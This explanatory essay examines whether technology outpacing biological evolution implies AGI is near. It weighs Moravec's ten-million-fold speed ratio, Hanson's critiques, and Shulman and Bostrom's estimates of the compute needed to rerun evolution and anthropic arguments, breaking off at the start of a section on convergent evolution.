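# Does technology's speed over biological evolution mean AGI is near? The argument and its limits

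## What the argument compares

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people at nearly all mental work. Forecasters disagree widely about when it will arrive. One old argument that it will arrive soon, the speed argument, is based on a comparison with biological evolution. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to get from the first nervous systems to the human brain, while computers double in power every year or two. On this argument, if machines are making the same progress millions of times faster, they should reach human-level intelligence within decades.

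Critics often accept those figures but reject the conclusion. They say AI advances through many small discoveries, and that reaching AGI from today's systems doesn't depend on a single breakthrough. In their view, these discoveries accumulate slowly, and the pace of evolution has no bearing on how quickly they do.

### Terms

The term AGI dates from a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, coined it independently in 2001 (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, 2026). Definitions have multiplied since, and the choice among them shifts forecasts by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the American research organisation RAND, counts a system as AGI if it performs most economically valuable work at or above the human level. The review also cites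 a 2023 survey that asked AI researchers two similar-sounding questions. The median forecast gave even odds of machines outperforming people at every task by 2047, but of the full automation of labour only by 2116. Full automation also requires employers to adopt the machines, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole 69-year gap.

A timeline, in this literature, is a forecast of when AGI will arrive, usually a spread of probabilities over many years. Discussion in 2026 ran mostly from the late 2020s to the 2040s, by the account in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*

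In AI, compute means the amount of calculation that goes into training or running a system. Its unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single step of arithmetic such as one addition or one multiplication. (FLOPS, with a capital S, usually means operations per second.) The totals are so large that people compare them by orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. A millionfold gap is six orders of magnitude, or about twenty doublings.

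Intel co-founder Gordon Moore observed that the number of transistors on a chip doubles roughly every two years. Writers often stretch this "Moore's law" to cover the amount of calculation a dollar buys, which has not grown at a fixed rate. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000), the roboticist Hans Moravec put the doubling time of calculation per dollar at two years before 1980, 18 months in the 1980s and one year in the 1990s.

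Besides better chips, AI benefits from algorithmic progress, which means improved methods that achieve the same result with less compute. Finding a way to train an equally good model with a third of the calculation has the same effect as making every chip three times as fast. The two kinds of gain multiply, so four times the compute and methods three times as efficient give a twelvefold gain.

Biological evolution works through natural selection. Offspring resemble their parents but vary, and some variants leave more offspring than others, so traits that help survival and reproduction spread over the generations. Nobody plans this, and selection doesn't favor a change now because it would be useful in the distant future. Every animal on the way from the first vertebrates to humans earned its place, in Moravec's words, "by being a survivor in its time". Small changes accumulate over these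 generations. In *35 thoughts about agi and 1 about gpt 5*, the programmer Steve Newman estimates that the design of the human brain reflects hundreds of millions of them.

### Distance and speed

Those who make the speed argument and those who reject it can both be right about their facts, because the facts concern different quantities. A rough equation keeps the quantities apart:

time to AGI = distance left ÷ speed of progress

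Knowing how many times faster technology moves than evolution gives a date for AGI only if one also assumes that AI is following evolution's path, from a known starting point to the same destination. A car travelling at 100 kilometres an hour is twenty times as fast as a walker, but its arrival time depends on how far it has left to go. It needs half an hour to cover 50 kilometres and a little over two days to cover 5,000, whatever the walker's speed. The comparison helps only if the walker has already made the same journey and we know how long it took. If it took a hundred hours on foot, it would take five by car.

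Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, makes the same point with a joke in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). The joke is "Moore's Law of Mad Science", under which the minimum IQ needed to destroy the Earth drops by one point every 18 months. Even if the law were exactly true, people would know that the problem was growing but could not date the catastrophe, because nobody knows today's minimum.

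Current research also lacks a clear framework for measuring how far AI still has to go. Burnell and colleagues wrote a paper at Google DeepMind to address this gap. They remark in passing that AI designs and training methods improve at a pace that makes evolution "pale in comparison". They propose to test systems on ten mental faculties, from perception to social cognition, and compare the results with those of a broad sample of adults with at least a secondary education. They found large gaps in the existing tests for several of the ten, including learning and attention.

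*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) measures the distance to AGI, which it defines as the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It adapts psychologists' tests to ten areas of cognition and gives GPT-4 a score of 27 percent and GPT-5 a score of 57 percent. The models were released about two and a half years apart, so the score rose by roughly twelve points a year. At that rate, the remaining 43 points would take about three and a half years. This is a legitimate use of the equation, but a fragile one, because the remaining points may be harder to gain than the earlier ones. The worst deficits were in long-term memory storage, and the scores don't show whether fixing them will take steady work or a new idea.

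The work left before AGI can also turn out to be larger than it looked. In *The AI Progress Paradox*, written when GPT-4 was new, Newman argues that the full size of some problems becomes clear only as people solve them. Self-driving cars gave promising results in a 2007 contest, and sixteen years later they had covered millions of miles with nobody at the wheel. They were still not ready for general use, because they kept meeting situations that no one had anticipated. One car, for example, drove into a construction area and got stuck in wet concrete. Newman estimated that AGI was decades away, which is now towards the late end of the estimates under discussion, but the argument doesn't depend on that estimate.

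Two people can also do the same division and get answers centuries apart. In 2000 Moravec judged personal computers a million times too weak to do the work of a human brain. Closing that gap would take twenty doublings, and computing power for a given price was doubling every year, so Moravec expected it to close in two or three decades. Robin Hanson, an economist who had spent eight years as an AI researcher, estimated progress in ability instead of computing power. In *AI Progress Estimate*, Hanson guessed in 2012 that the field had come 5 to 10 percent of the way to human-level abilities in twenty years, at least in the probability-related areas Hanson knew best, and had not noticeably sped up. At that pace, the rest would take 180 years if the field had come 10 percent of the way, or 380 years if it had come 5 percent.

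Moravec measured how far the hardware had to go and Hanson measured how far the skills had to go, and it is far from obvious that one measure can substitute for the other. Hanson's version has the further weakness of assuming a constant speed. He later asked specialists in other subfields, and in 2013 Claire Cardie estimated that natural language processing had come 20 percent of the way in twenty years. At that pace, the rest would take another 80 years. Ten years later, GPT-4 was passing the bar exam. That is well short of everything people do with language, but it is hard to reconcile with 80 more years of steady progress. Either the distance was shorter than it looked or the speed had changed, and we can't tell which from Hanson's calculation.

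### Large steps or small ones

Even a correct distance and a correct speed don't show whether the remaining progress will come in a few large pieces or many small ones. Hanson calls this lumpiness and explained why it matters in a 2019 interview with AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI (*Conversation with Robin Hanson*). Suppose the average wait for AGI is 200 years. If AGI requires one discovery that could come at any time, there is a 1-in-200 chance of it every year, including next year. If AGI requires a great many small advances, those that come early and those that come late roughly cancel out, and the wait will be 200 years, give or take perhaps 10 percent.

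A simple model supports Hanson's point. In it, AGI requires *n* discoveries, made one after another, each equally hard and each with the same chance of success in every year of searching. The standard deviation, or typical distance from the average wait, is that average divided by the square root of *n*. If the average wait for AGI is 200 years and only one discovery is needed, the standard deviation is also 200 years, and the chance of success within the first decade is about 5 percent. If the same 200 years is instead split among a hundred discoveries averaging two years each, the standard deviation falls to 20 years and the chance of success within the first decade is practically nil.

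Small steps therefore make the date of AGI more predictable only for a forecaster who knows roughly how many steps remain, and they don't make the date earlier or later. Hanson grants that a forecaster with no idea how close AGI is would still face a wide range of possible dates, even if progress were smooth.

People often confuse the three questions: how fast AI is improving, how close AGI is, and whether reaching it requires a breakthrough. The claim that AGI needs no breakthrough doesn't imply that AI is improving quickly or that AGI is close, so people on both sides of the debate can hold it. Moravec wrote that "no great intellectual leaps should be required" and expected machines with humanlike power in about thirty years. Hanson also thinks that innovation is mostly "lots of little things", but he told AI Impacts that human-level AI was probably at least a century away.

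Recent disagreements divide along the same lines. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, recorded in July 2026, the podcast host Rob Wiblin listed four uncertainties that divide the field. One is how broad a range of skills an AI needs before it can improve itself unaided, which is a question of distance. Another is whether current models mostly lack some crucial ability that is hard to train. If they do, both the distance and the size of the next step are in doubt. The other two concern speed: how far training on tasks with checkable answers, such as coding, carries over to messier work, and how much faster research would go if AI did all of it.

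### Four positions

The speed argument is mainly Moravec's. He described computing as re-evolving the mind at ten million times the original speed. The related evolutionary argument doesn't rely on that ratio. It holds that because blind evolution produced human-level intelligence, engineers, who can plan, can probably produce it too. The philosopher David Chalmers has proposed a version of it, and Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman have set out its steps and examined each. The accumulation view is that AI advances through many small discoveries and that AGI needs no single breakthrough. Of the writers discussed here, Hanson defends this view most fully. Moravec shares its premise but draws the opposite conclusion about when AGI will arrive.

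On the breakthrough view, AGI needs at least one major idea that nobody has yet found, and no trend line shows when somebody will find it. John McCarthy, a founder of AI research and Moravec's adviser, took this side in 1976. His *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* warned that the ideas of the day might not produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power. Moravec recalled in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004) that McCarthy used to say the field was short of theory by "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins". Yudkowsky argues that people who don't know how much computing power AGI requires cannot use a graph of computing power to predict when it will arrive. More recently, *unsolved research problems on the road to agi* names six problems that basic research has yet to solve, among them continual learning (going on learning after training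 ends) and learning from far less data.

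## The case that computing retraces evolution millions of times faster

Over about 25 years, Moravec compared machines with nervous systems in several ways, and the later comparisons consistently suggested that machines were advancing about ten million times faster than nervous systems had evolved. This ratio holds up fairly well, but predicting a date for AGI from it requires a further assumption, which Moravec stated openly and which is much easier to doubt.

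### Where the ten million comes from

The best-known version compares doubling times. Animals with nerve cells became common in the Cambrian explosion, a burst of new animal forms a little over half a billion years ago. Moravec (2000) writes in *Ripples and Puddles* that the mass of the largest nervous systems has doubled about every 15 million years since then, from a fraction of a microgram to several kilograms. He says machines are growing more complex in the same exponential way, "but 10 million times as fast".

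Dividing evolution's doubling time of 15 million years by computing's one to two years gives a ratio of 7.5 to 15 million, or roughly ten million. If the animal record starts 550 million years ago, it allows nearly 37 doublings, enough to turn a twentieth of a microgram into several kilograms. Computers would complete as many in 37 years at one doubling a year, or in 73 years at one every two years. Those times cover the full set of doublings, but the calculation doesn't establish when computers started.

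Later in 2000, Moravec made the comparison again, this time between the number of neurons in large nervous systems and the bits of memory in large computers.

| Animals | Neurons | Computers | Bits of memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wormlike animals, 570 million years ago | a few hundred | about 1940 | a few hundred |
| First vertebrates, 470 million years ago | about 100,000 | 1955 | 100,000 |
| Amphibians, 370 million years ago | a few million | 1965 | millions |
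| Early primates, after 65 million years ago | up to several billion | 1995 | several billion |
| Apes, 30 million years ago | 20 billion | 2000 | tens of billions |
| Humans | about 100 billion | about 2005 (a forecast) | 100 billion |

By this measure, 570 million years of animal evolution correspond to 65 years of machines, a ratio of just under nine million. The close agreement between two different measures is reassuring, but Moravec pointed out that matching one neuron to one bit is arbitrary. If a neuron is equivalent to a thousand bits, every computer date moves about ten doublings later and the ratio stays the same. The method can therefore estimate how much faster computing develops, but not which stage of evolution it has reached. An ordinary laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory now holds about 130 billion bits, more than the number of neurons in a human brain, but nobody takes this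 as evidence that laptops think.

Moravec (2003) used this speed to estimate a date in *Robots, After All*. Animals took about 200 million years to get from the first nervous systems to brains as capable as a guppy's, and robots had made similar progress in about 20 years. Another 350 million years of human ancestry remained, so at the same rate robots should need about 35 more years, until the late 2030s. He wrote that this holds if "evolutionary time roughly estimates engineering difficulty".

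This version has the advantage of comparing what animals and robots can do, instead of what they are made of. In 1980 a robot at Stanford took five hours to cross 30 metres of obstacles, a performance Moravec rated as sluglike. By 2000 his own robots were building detailed three-dimensional maps of their surroundings, and he judged them comparable to a guppy. But these are one expert's judgements, and they concern navigation, which is a small part of what people do with their minds.

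Freitas (1979) estimated such a ratio before Moravec did. In *Xenology*, a book about extraterrestrial life, he guessed that machines under human direction evolve 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than living things. He argued that people went from axes and shovels to moon rockets in a thousand years, while a comparable increase in the power of living things took 10 to 100 million years, ending in the giant dinosaurs. He also cited horse breeders, who in 300 years had partly reversed 30 million years of evolution by producing a tiny horse. For machines that help to design other machines, he raised the figure to between one and ten million, based on the growth of computer memory. The ratio therefore varies by three orders of magnitude depending on what is measured, and Moravec's figure of ten million is for computing, one of the fastest-moving technologies ever.

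The inventor Ray Kurzweil extended the idea in a 2001 essay on what he calls the law of accelerating returns. He argues that both biological and technological evolution use the products of each stage to create the next, so progress keeps speeding up and even the doubling times shrink. Moravec's figures, in which computing's doubling time fell from two years to one, fit this pattern. If Kurzweil is right, assuming a constant ratio of ten million is too cautious. But like Moore's law, his law is a regularity in past data that could stop.

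### Why design is faster than selection

There are good reasons to expect a large ratio of some kind. One is that selection works only as fast as animals breed. Suppose a mutation gives its carriers 3 percent more offspring in a population of 100,000. By a standard approximation in population genetics, the number of generations it needs to spread to everyone is

2 × ln(*N*) ÷ *s*

where *N* is the size of the population and *s* is the advantage. That comes to 2 × 11.5 ÷ 0.03, or about 768 generations. For a species with 20-year generations, it is some 15,000 years. The mutation also has only about a 6 percent chance (2*s*) of spreading at all, because most new mutations die out by bad luck while few animals carry them. A manufacturer who finds a part that works 3 percent better can put it into next year's model.

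Engineers can also look ahead. They can reject a design on paper, or spend years on a component that will be useless until somebody finishes another one. Natural selection can't look ahead, so if a gene helps only in combination with a second gene, selection barely favors it until the second is common.

Technology can also advance faster than evolution because engineers can copy designs. *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (Moravec, 1978) recounts that octopuses and vertebrates evolved their eyes separately. In the octopus, the optic nerve joins the retina from behind, so the animal has no blind spot. Vertebrates have one, and even over hundreds of millions of years they have had no way to copy the better layout. Genes do sometimes cross between species, through viruses or interbreeding, but not on the scale of an eye. An engineer who saw the octopus's version could copy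 it within weeks. Freitas cites the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as making a similar point, that people can combine two separate improvements directly, while evolution depends on a lucky recombination.

Natural selection also acts on many traits besides intelligence. A clever mouse may die of an infection, while a duller one survives because it has thicker fur. Brain tissue uses a lot of energy, so for many animals a bigger brain is a net disadvantage. A laboratory that wants better reasoning, however, can test its programs on reasoning alone and keep the ones that do best.

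Moravec also argued that building in stages makes design much faster. Suppose a device has twelve parts and each part could take ten forms. Trying every combination would take a trillion trials. Perfecting four subassemblies of three parts each takes only 4 × 1,000 trials, plus perhaps 10,000 more to fit the subassemblies together. The result will probably be bulkier and less efficient than the best possible design, but it arrives far sooner. Evolution also builds in stages, having made cells out of proteins and organs out of cells, so this is less of an advantage over evolution than it may seem. On Moravec's account, evolution lacks the exchange of ideas and the ability to predict how a trial will turn out.

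These reasons make it plausible that engineers can work much faster than natural selection once they know what they are trying to build, but we can't derive the figure of ten million, or any other figure, from them.

### Thirty years at one MIPS

By the late 1990s, computers had existed for half a century but robots had barely reached the level of insects, which was an obvious problem for the speed argument. Many long-serving AI researchers thought AGI would probably take a few more centuries.

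Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, replied that AI had not really had fifty years of progress, because for thirty of them it "marked time". Between 1960 and 1990 computing power in general grew a hundred thousandfold, yet the typical AI program still ran at about 1 MIPS, or one million instructions per second. The reason was money. In the 1950s AI laboratories had the largest computers available, but as the early promise faded they moved to medium-sized machines, and in the 1970s they made do with ageing ones. The price of a 1-MIPS machine then fell from $100,000 in the early 1980s to about $10,000 by the middle of the decade and $1,000 in 1990, but laboratories used the savings to buy more computers instead of faster ones. By 1990 everyone who wanted a machine could have one, and the power available to each program finally started to climb, reaching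 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 by 1998.

Programs soon began to read print and recognise speech, and vehicles drove themselves across the country. In 1996 a program running for five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer proved a conjecture in algebra that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years. Chess was close to a control group for Moravec's argument. It had largely been spared the freeze because computer companies lent chess programmers their fastest machines for the publicity, and in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov.

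The plateau is a good answer to the charge that fifty years of work had produced only insect-level machines, but it commits Moravec to the view that hardware sets the pace of AI. Hanson (1998) challenged this view in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*. He asked why we shouldn't dismiss most researchers and buy supercomputers for the rest if progress depends on the power of the typical researcher's computer.

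Moravec answered with a small model in which a computer does 100 MIPS in the first year, human-level AI needs 100 million MIPS, and the price of computing halves every year. A thousand researchers with ordinary machines would have the hardware they need in year 20. If the same money went to ten researchers, they would have it in year 14. But he didn't believe ten people could get through enough trial and error in that time. He wrote that computing had moved ten million times as fast as evolution because hundreds of thousands of workers had made "frequent small and occasional large contributions".

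This concession matters because it makes the ratio depend on how many people were working and how hard their problems were, and either could change before AGI arrives. Hanson replied that a proper model would need the number of trials required, the resources each one takes, and how the number of trials grows with the number of researchers. Moravec had estimated that evolution ran at most 10<sup>18</sup> survival experiments, including the failures, but he had no such figure for engineering.

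Moravec's best reply on this point came two years later. He argued that nature carried out its experiments at a roughly steady rate while brains grew exponentially more complex, so a steady engineering effort should be able to keep up with exponentially growing computers, particularly as the computers take over more of the search. This is plausible, but it again assumes that each doubling of brainpower gives engineers a problem no harder than the one before.

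Hanson's second objection was that Moravec's examples of progress that tracked hardware (chess, image analysis, and speech and handwriting recognition) came from fields that many AI researchers had avoided because they seemed limited by computing power. Those researchers worked instead on problems that seemed limited by how much a program knew, and there was no particular reason to expect faster chips to help with those. Moravec granted that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers got vast computing power overnight, but maintained that computing power was what held AI back at the time.

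Events since then support Moravec. Language looked like the clearest case of a field limited by knowledge, and the programs that mastered much of it got their knowledge by training on enormous amounts of text, which takes a lot of compute. They also needed new training methods, so their success doesn't show that hardware alone would have been enough.

### Whether time measures difficulty

The 35-year forecast assumes that evolutionary time is a fair measure of engineering difficulty. The fossil record, as Moravec described it, gives one reason to doubt this. Around 220 million years ago the largest dinosaurs already had several billion neurons, and that number changed only slowly until they died out 65 million years ago. Those 155 million years are more than a quarter of the whole record. At ten million to one, they count as about 15 years of engineering, even though the largest brains hardly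 improved. Perhaps the next step was very hard, but it seems at least as likely that large dinosaurs were doing well enough without cleverer brains, in which case engineers would have no reason to expect a similar delay.

McCarthy raised a related point in 1976 in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec*. Moravec's draft had credited evolution with producing a technological civilisation in two billion years, but McCarthy noted that most of that time had apparently gone into the lower levels of life, perhaps into single cells that had not yet evolved sex. Moravec's later versions avoid most of this problem by counting from the first nervous systems. But the difficulty is general, since a trait may take a long time to appear in the fossil record because it was hard to evolve, because the population was small, or because there was no selection pressure for it.

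The weight of the heaviest nervous system alive is also a doubtful measure of progress. On Moravec's trend it doubles every 15 million years, and the sperm whale now holds the record. If that record is about 6 kilograms, the trend implies that some animal had a brain as heavy as ours, about 1.5 kilograms, 30 million years ago, yet no civilisation followed. Moravec himself wrote in 1978 that elephants and some whales have larger brains than people, and he suspected that humans might not be the most intelligent animals individually. McCarthy thought that humans probably were the most intelligent.

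A defender of the speed argument can treat brain size as a minimum requirement for intelligence, however long evolution runs. Moravec observed that every animal whose behaviour suggests near-human intelligence has around a hundred billion neurons, while a bee has about a million and a slug about a thousand. On this reading, the growth of hardware shows when human-level intelligence becomes possible but not how much later it will be achieved, so the argument gives an earliest date instead of an expected one. Even that date assumes that engineers will need at least as much hardware as evolution used.

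AI has also not retraced evolution very closely. Moravec expected robots to acquire the senses and reflexes of a lizard, then the learning of a mouse, then a monkey's model of the world, with abstract reasoning last. He doubted that anyone could work in the other direction, and asked whether pools can "be filled surface down". Yet programs passed bar examinations before any robot could be trusted with ordinary housework. That is good news for those who hope for AGI soon, but it weakens the forecast. If machines reach the stages in a different order, the time that animals spent on each is a poor guide to the time that remains.

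### What engineers inherit

In *Intelligence is not Artificial*, Scaruffi (2018) raises a different objection to the claim that a machine achieved in a few years what took evolution millions. Every machine depends on the millions of years of evolution that produced its makers. "WE evolved it", he writes, and if people died out tomorrow, machines would stop progressing. Counted this way, the computer took as long as the human brain, plus a few decades.

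This is right about who deserves the credit, but it gives little reason to expect AGI later. Engineers don't have to evolve again before they design the next chip, and they can draw on everything earlier engineers wrote down. Moravec counted this inheritance as a benefit and said the journey would be easier the second time, since the history of vertebrates supplies a map.

Scaruffi's objection weakens the ratio more. Human intelligence has guided computing at every stage, while no intelligence guided evolution from worms to humans. The figure of ten million therefore measures how fast existing minds improve their tools, and so far those tools have been much simpler than the minds that build them. Progress may be just as fast when those minds try to build their equals, but the record of the first nervous systems isn't evidence either way, because it involved no minds building anything.

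A famous example of the opposite mistake, forgetting that engineers are intelligent, is a 1903 *New York Times* editorial. On October 7 of that year, a flying machine designed by Samuel Langley, the secretary of the Smithsonian Institution, fell straight into the Potomac River. Two days later the *Times* published *Flying Machines Which Do Not Fly*. Its writer reasoned that a bird with rudimentary wings might need a thousand years to become fit for easy flight, and a bird with no wings ten thousand. The writer thought machines would take longer because a bird keeps trying to fly and living matter can assist its own development, whereas wood and iron are passive. The writer concluded that mathematicians and mechanics might evolve a working flying machine in one to ten million years.

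The editorial writer made the same kind of comparison as Moravec but put engineers a thousand times slower than evolution, while Moravec put them ten million times faster. The two estimates differ by a factor of ten billion. The Wright brothers flew 69 days after the editorial appeared. The writer credited the bird's efforts but overlooked that engineers could also keep trying, and could learn from each failure without waiting for a new generation.

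Even a correct ratio between the speeds of technology and evolution would not have predicted flight in 1903, so this case doesn't support the speed argument. The date depended on how much work on flight remained, and judging that required studying engines and gliders rather than birds. Moravec concluded from aviation that progress is painfully slow without enough power and that "with enough power anything will fly". He cited Langley's earlier steam-driven aircraft as an example of that slow progress. By 1903, however, Langley had a petrol engine of about 50 horsepower, roughly four times as powerful as the Wrights', and his machine still ended up in the river. The Wrights had spent years on gliders, learning how to balance and steer an aircraft.

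## The case that engineers can repeat what blind evolution did

Birds were proof that something heavier than air can fly, though they didn't show when people would do it. In the evolutionary argument, the human brain is likewise proof that ordinary matter can be intelligent.

In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) argues from two premises: evolution produced human-level intelligence, and if evolution produced it, people can produce human-level AI before long. He concludes that they will, unless something like a war or a decision to stop prevents it.

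Chalmers also notes that a critic might resist the argument by saying that evolution relied on processes no machine can copy, on a history too complex to reproduce, or on an enormous amount of luck. To rule out these objections, Chalmers suggests adding "mechanically and nonmiraculously" to both premises, so that the critic has to claim that evolution had supernatural help or something nearly as strange. Chalmers puts extraordinary luck in the same group, but it doesn't fit very well. A biologist could reasonably believe in it, since a long run of improbable mutations breaks no law of nature.

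### Two versions of the argument

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, separate two arguments that people tend to run together. They call the first the argument from problem difficulty:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If it did, then producing human intelligence is "non-hard" for evolution.
3. If it is non-hard for evolution, it is not extremely difficult for engineers.
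4. If it is not extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably do it before too long.

"Non-hard" means roughly that a smooth path of small improvements leads from the first nervous systems to human-level brains, so intelligence evolves on most planets with life. In the opposite case, which Shulman and Bostrom call Hard Intelligence, workable designs are so rare that evolution produces one on perhaps 1 in 10<sup>1000</sup> planets with life.

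Their second version, the argument from evolutionary algorithms, keeps the first two premises but replaces the others with a claim about computers. A genetic algorithm is a program that tests candidate designs, copies the best ones with random changes, and repeats. If computers will soon be fast enough to run as much selection as our ancestors went through, engineers could breed an intelligent program without understanding how it works.

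Shulman and Bostrom accept the first premise and are willing to grant the fourth, so the first version depends on the second and third. The third requires some optimism about engineers, and the evidence for that optimism has to come from somewhere other than evolution. A reader who is optimistic enough doesn't need the argument, because sufficiently clever engineers would solve the problem even if it were extremely hard for evolution. The argument can therefore persuade only people who are already moderately confident in engineers.

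In the talk *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, Shulman supports the third premise by treating evolution's success at a problem as an upper bound on how hard that problem is for anyone who can plan ahead. People have mastered fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission, all of which are relatively hard for evolution. These examples show that engineers beat evolution in some areas, but not that they can match it in all of them.

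### The cost of rerunning evolution

The computation required for the second version can at least be estimated. Shulman and Bostrom leave out everything that happened before nervous systems, since engineers using electrically powered computers don't have to reinvent the chemistry of the cell. They then count neurons instead of animals, because most of the computation in artificial evolution goes into testing the candidates, and testing a brain probably means simulating it.

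About 10<sup>19</sup> insects are alive at any time, and if each had as many neurons as a fruit fly (100,000), together they would have 10<sup>24</sup> neurons. Shulman and Bostrom add a factor of ten for all other animals to get 10<sup>25</sup>. Before farming, all humans together accounted for less than a ten-millionth of that. Moravec's upper limit of 10<sup>18</sup> survival experiments in all of evolution is smaller than the number of insects alive today, which gives an idea of how rough such counts are.

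The cost of simulating a neuron depends on the detail. A very simple model takes about 1,000 FLOPS, and one that reproduces the neuron's electrical behaviour realistically takes 1.2 million. Models that divide each neuron into many compartments cost another three or four orders of magnitude, up to about 10<sup>10</sup> FLOPS. In the other direction, models that treat groups of neurons as single units could bring the cost down to about 1 FLOPS per neuron. Finally, fitting a billion years of evolution into one year means running everything a billion times faster than life:

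10<sup>25</sup> neurons × 1 to 10<sup>10</sup> FLOPS × 10<sup>9</sup> = 10<sup>34</sup> to 10<sup>44</sup> FLOPS

The paper's printed range is 10<sup>31</sup> to 10<sup>44</sup>. The upper end matches the inputs, but the lower end seems to be a thousand times too low. Subtracting the three orders of magnitude for simplified models twice would produce exactly 10<sup>31</sup>, but this explanation is only a guess.

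The correction supports Shulman and Bostrom's conclusion that even another century of Moore's law would not close the gap. The most powerful supercomputer of the time, Japan's K computer, ran at 10<sup>16</sup> FLOPS, and ordinary computers were becoming ten times as powerful about every 6.7 years. At that rate, the gap of fifteen orders of magnitude implied by the printed lower figure would close in almost exactly a century, while the corrected gap of eighteen would take about 120 years.

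However, engineers wouldn't have to copy evolution's waste, such as the mutations that keep recurring even though they have always been lethal. Natural selection also tests each animal over a whole lifetime, when a short test of reasoning might be enough. Suppose, for illustration, that a few minutes of testing can replace a month of an insect's life, which saves four orders of magnitude. If only a thousandth of natural selection was relevant to intelligence, that saves three more, and a better choice of mutations might save another three. Together these save ten orders of magnitude, but nobody has measured any of these numbers. A more cautious person could estimate five, and someone who expects much more from clever search could estimate 25. Shulman and Bostrom mention all three figures and say they have no good basis for choosing among them.

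The choice decides the result. The table starts from the corrected range and assumes that computers kept improving at the same rate after 2012.

| Savings from better search | FLOPS needed for a one-year run | Years of progress needed after 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10<sup>34</sup> to 10<sup>44</sup> | about 120 to 190 |
| 5 orders of magnitude | 10<sup>29</sup> to 10<sup>39</sup> | about 85 to 155 |
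| 10 orders of magnitude | 10<sup>24</sup> to 10<sup>34</sup> | about 55 to 120 |
| 25 orders of magnitude | 10<sup>9</sup> to 10<sup>19</sup> | none to 20 |

The most favourable estimate in the table implies that an ordinary phone could evolve a human-level mind in a year, and nobody has come close to doing that. The other estimates still span well over a century. The simulated animals also need a world to live in, which adds to the computation. Simulating real physics down to the particles would be hopeless. Putting the candidates into robot bodies would be no better, since robots learn in real time and might need millions of years. Shulman and Bostrom think an artificial environment designed to reward reasoning would work better than a copy of nature. That seems right, but they still doubt that the total computation can come down far enough for this version of the argument to succeed.

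Engineers may never need to rerun evolution to build AGI. Developers trained the large AI models of the 2020s largely on text that people had written, using a method that calculates which way to adjust each connection, rather than breeding the models from random variations. The computation needed to rerun evolution is therefore better treated as an upper limit on what AGI would require than as a forecast. Ajeya Cotra later used an estimate of this kind as the most demanding of her biological anchors.

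### Why our own existence is weak evidence

Both versions depend on the second premise, that intelligence was not hard for evolution to produce. If that premise is false, even the largest figures in the table are too small, because engineers would have to simulate evolution on a vast number of planets before intelligence evolved on one of them.

Shulman points out that we can't infer how hard intelligence is to evolve from the fact that it evolved on Earth, the only planet where we know evolution has happened. The same kind of inference does work for sonar, which bats and dolphins have. If sonar were extremely hard to evolve, we would expect to find no animals with it, so finding some is good evidence that it isn't. We could never find that intelligence had failed to evolve, because there would be nobody to look. Whether intelligence arises on nearly every living planet or on 1 in 10<sup>1000</sup>,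 everyone who asks the question lives on a planet where it did. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only some outcomes leave anyone to observe them.

Philosophers disagree about how to correct for it, and the two leading methods give opposite answers. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate them with a thought experiment. God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people, in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If tails, he creates a thousand people, in rooms 1 to 1,000. You wake up knowing all this, and then discover that your room is one of the first ten. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

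Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), you should reason as if you were picked at random from all the observers in your reference class, the group you count yourself among. Before you see your room number, heads and tails are equally likely, because somebody in your position exists either way. Everyone is in the first ten rooms if the coin landed heads, but only 1 percent are if it landed tails. Finding yourself in one of those ten rooms therefore makes heads a hundred times as likely as tails, which gives heads a probability of 100/101.

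The self-indication assumption (SIA) is the further claim that your existence is evidence for theories on which more observers exist. Tails creates a hundred times as many people, so you should start out thinking tails is a hundred times as likely as heads. Learning that your room number is low then favours heads by a hundred to one, and the two effects cancel.

| | Before you see the room number | After you see a low number |
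|---|---|---|
| SSA | heads and tails equally likely | heads 100 times as likely |
| SIA | tails 100 times as likely | heads and tails equally likely |

The same reasoning applies with planets in place of rooms. Under SSA with a reference class of evolved intelligent beings, the fact that we evolved is no evidence about whether intelligence is hard to evolve, since all such beings find that they evolved. Under SIA, it is extremely strong evidence that intelligence evolves easily. Easy evolution would produce about 10<sup>1000</sup> times as many observers like us as Hard Intelligence would, so SIA multiplies its odds relative to Hard Intelligence by the same factor. Shulman and Bostrom calculate that even if the rest of the evidence favoured Hard Intelligence by a trillion trillion to one, a believer in SIA should be willing to bet ten billion dollars against one cent that Hard Intelligence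 is false.

An example from Shulman makes SIA seem natural. A radio show tosses a coin, then calls one random number from the directory if it lands heads or a hundred if it lands tails. If your phone rings, tails is much more likely than heads. The dispute is whether existing is like getting a call. You existed before the phone rang and might not have been called, but it is far from obvious that anyone was waiting to exist.

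SIA also has implications that many people find absurd. If you assign any nonzero probability to the universe containing infinitely many observers like you, SIA makes you certain that it does. It seems unwise to rest a claim about engineering on a principle that can settle the size of the universe without observation. Those who reject SIA need evidence that engineers can repeat what evolution did, and the selection effect must not undermine that evidence.

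### Octopuses, crows and elephants

One source of such evidence is convergent evolution, in which separate lineages evolve the same ability. The selection effect guarantees only that intelligence evolved in our own ancestors, not that anything clever evolved in other lineages.

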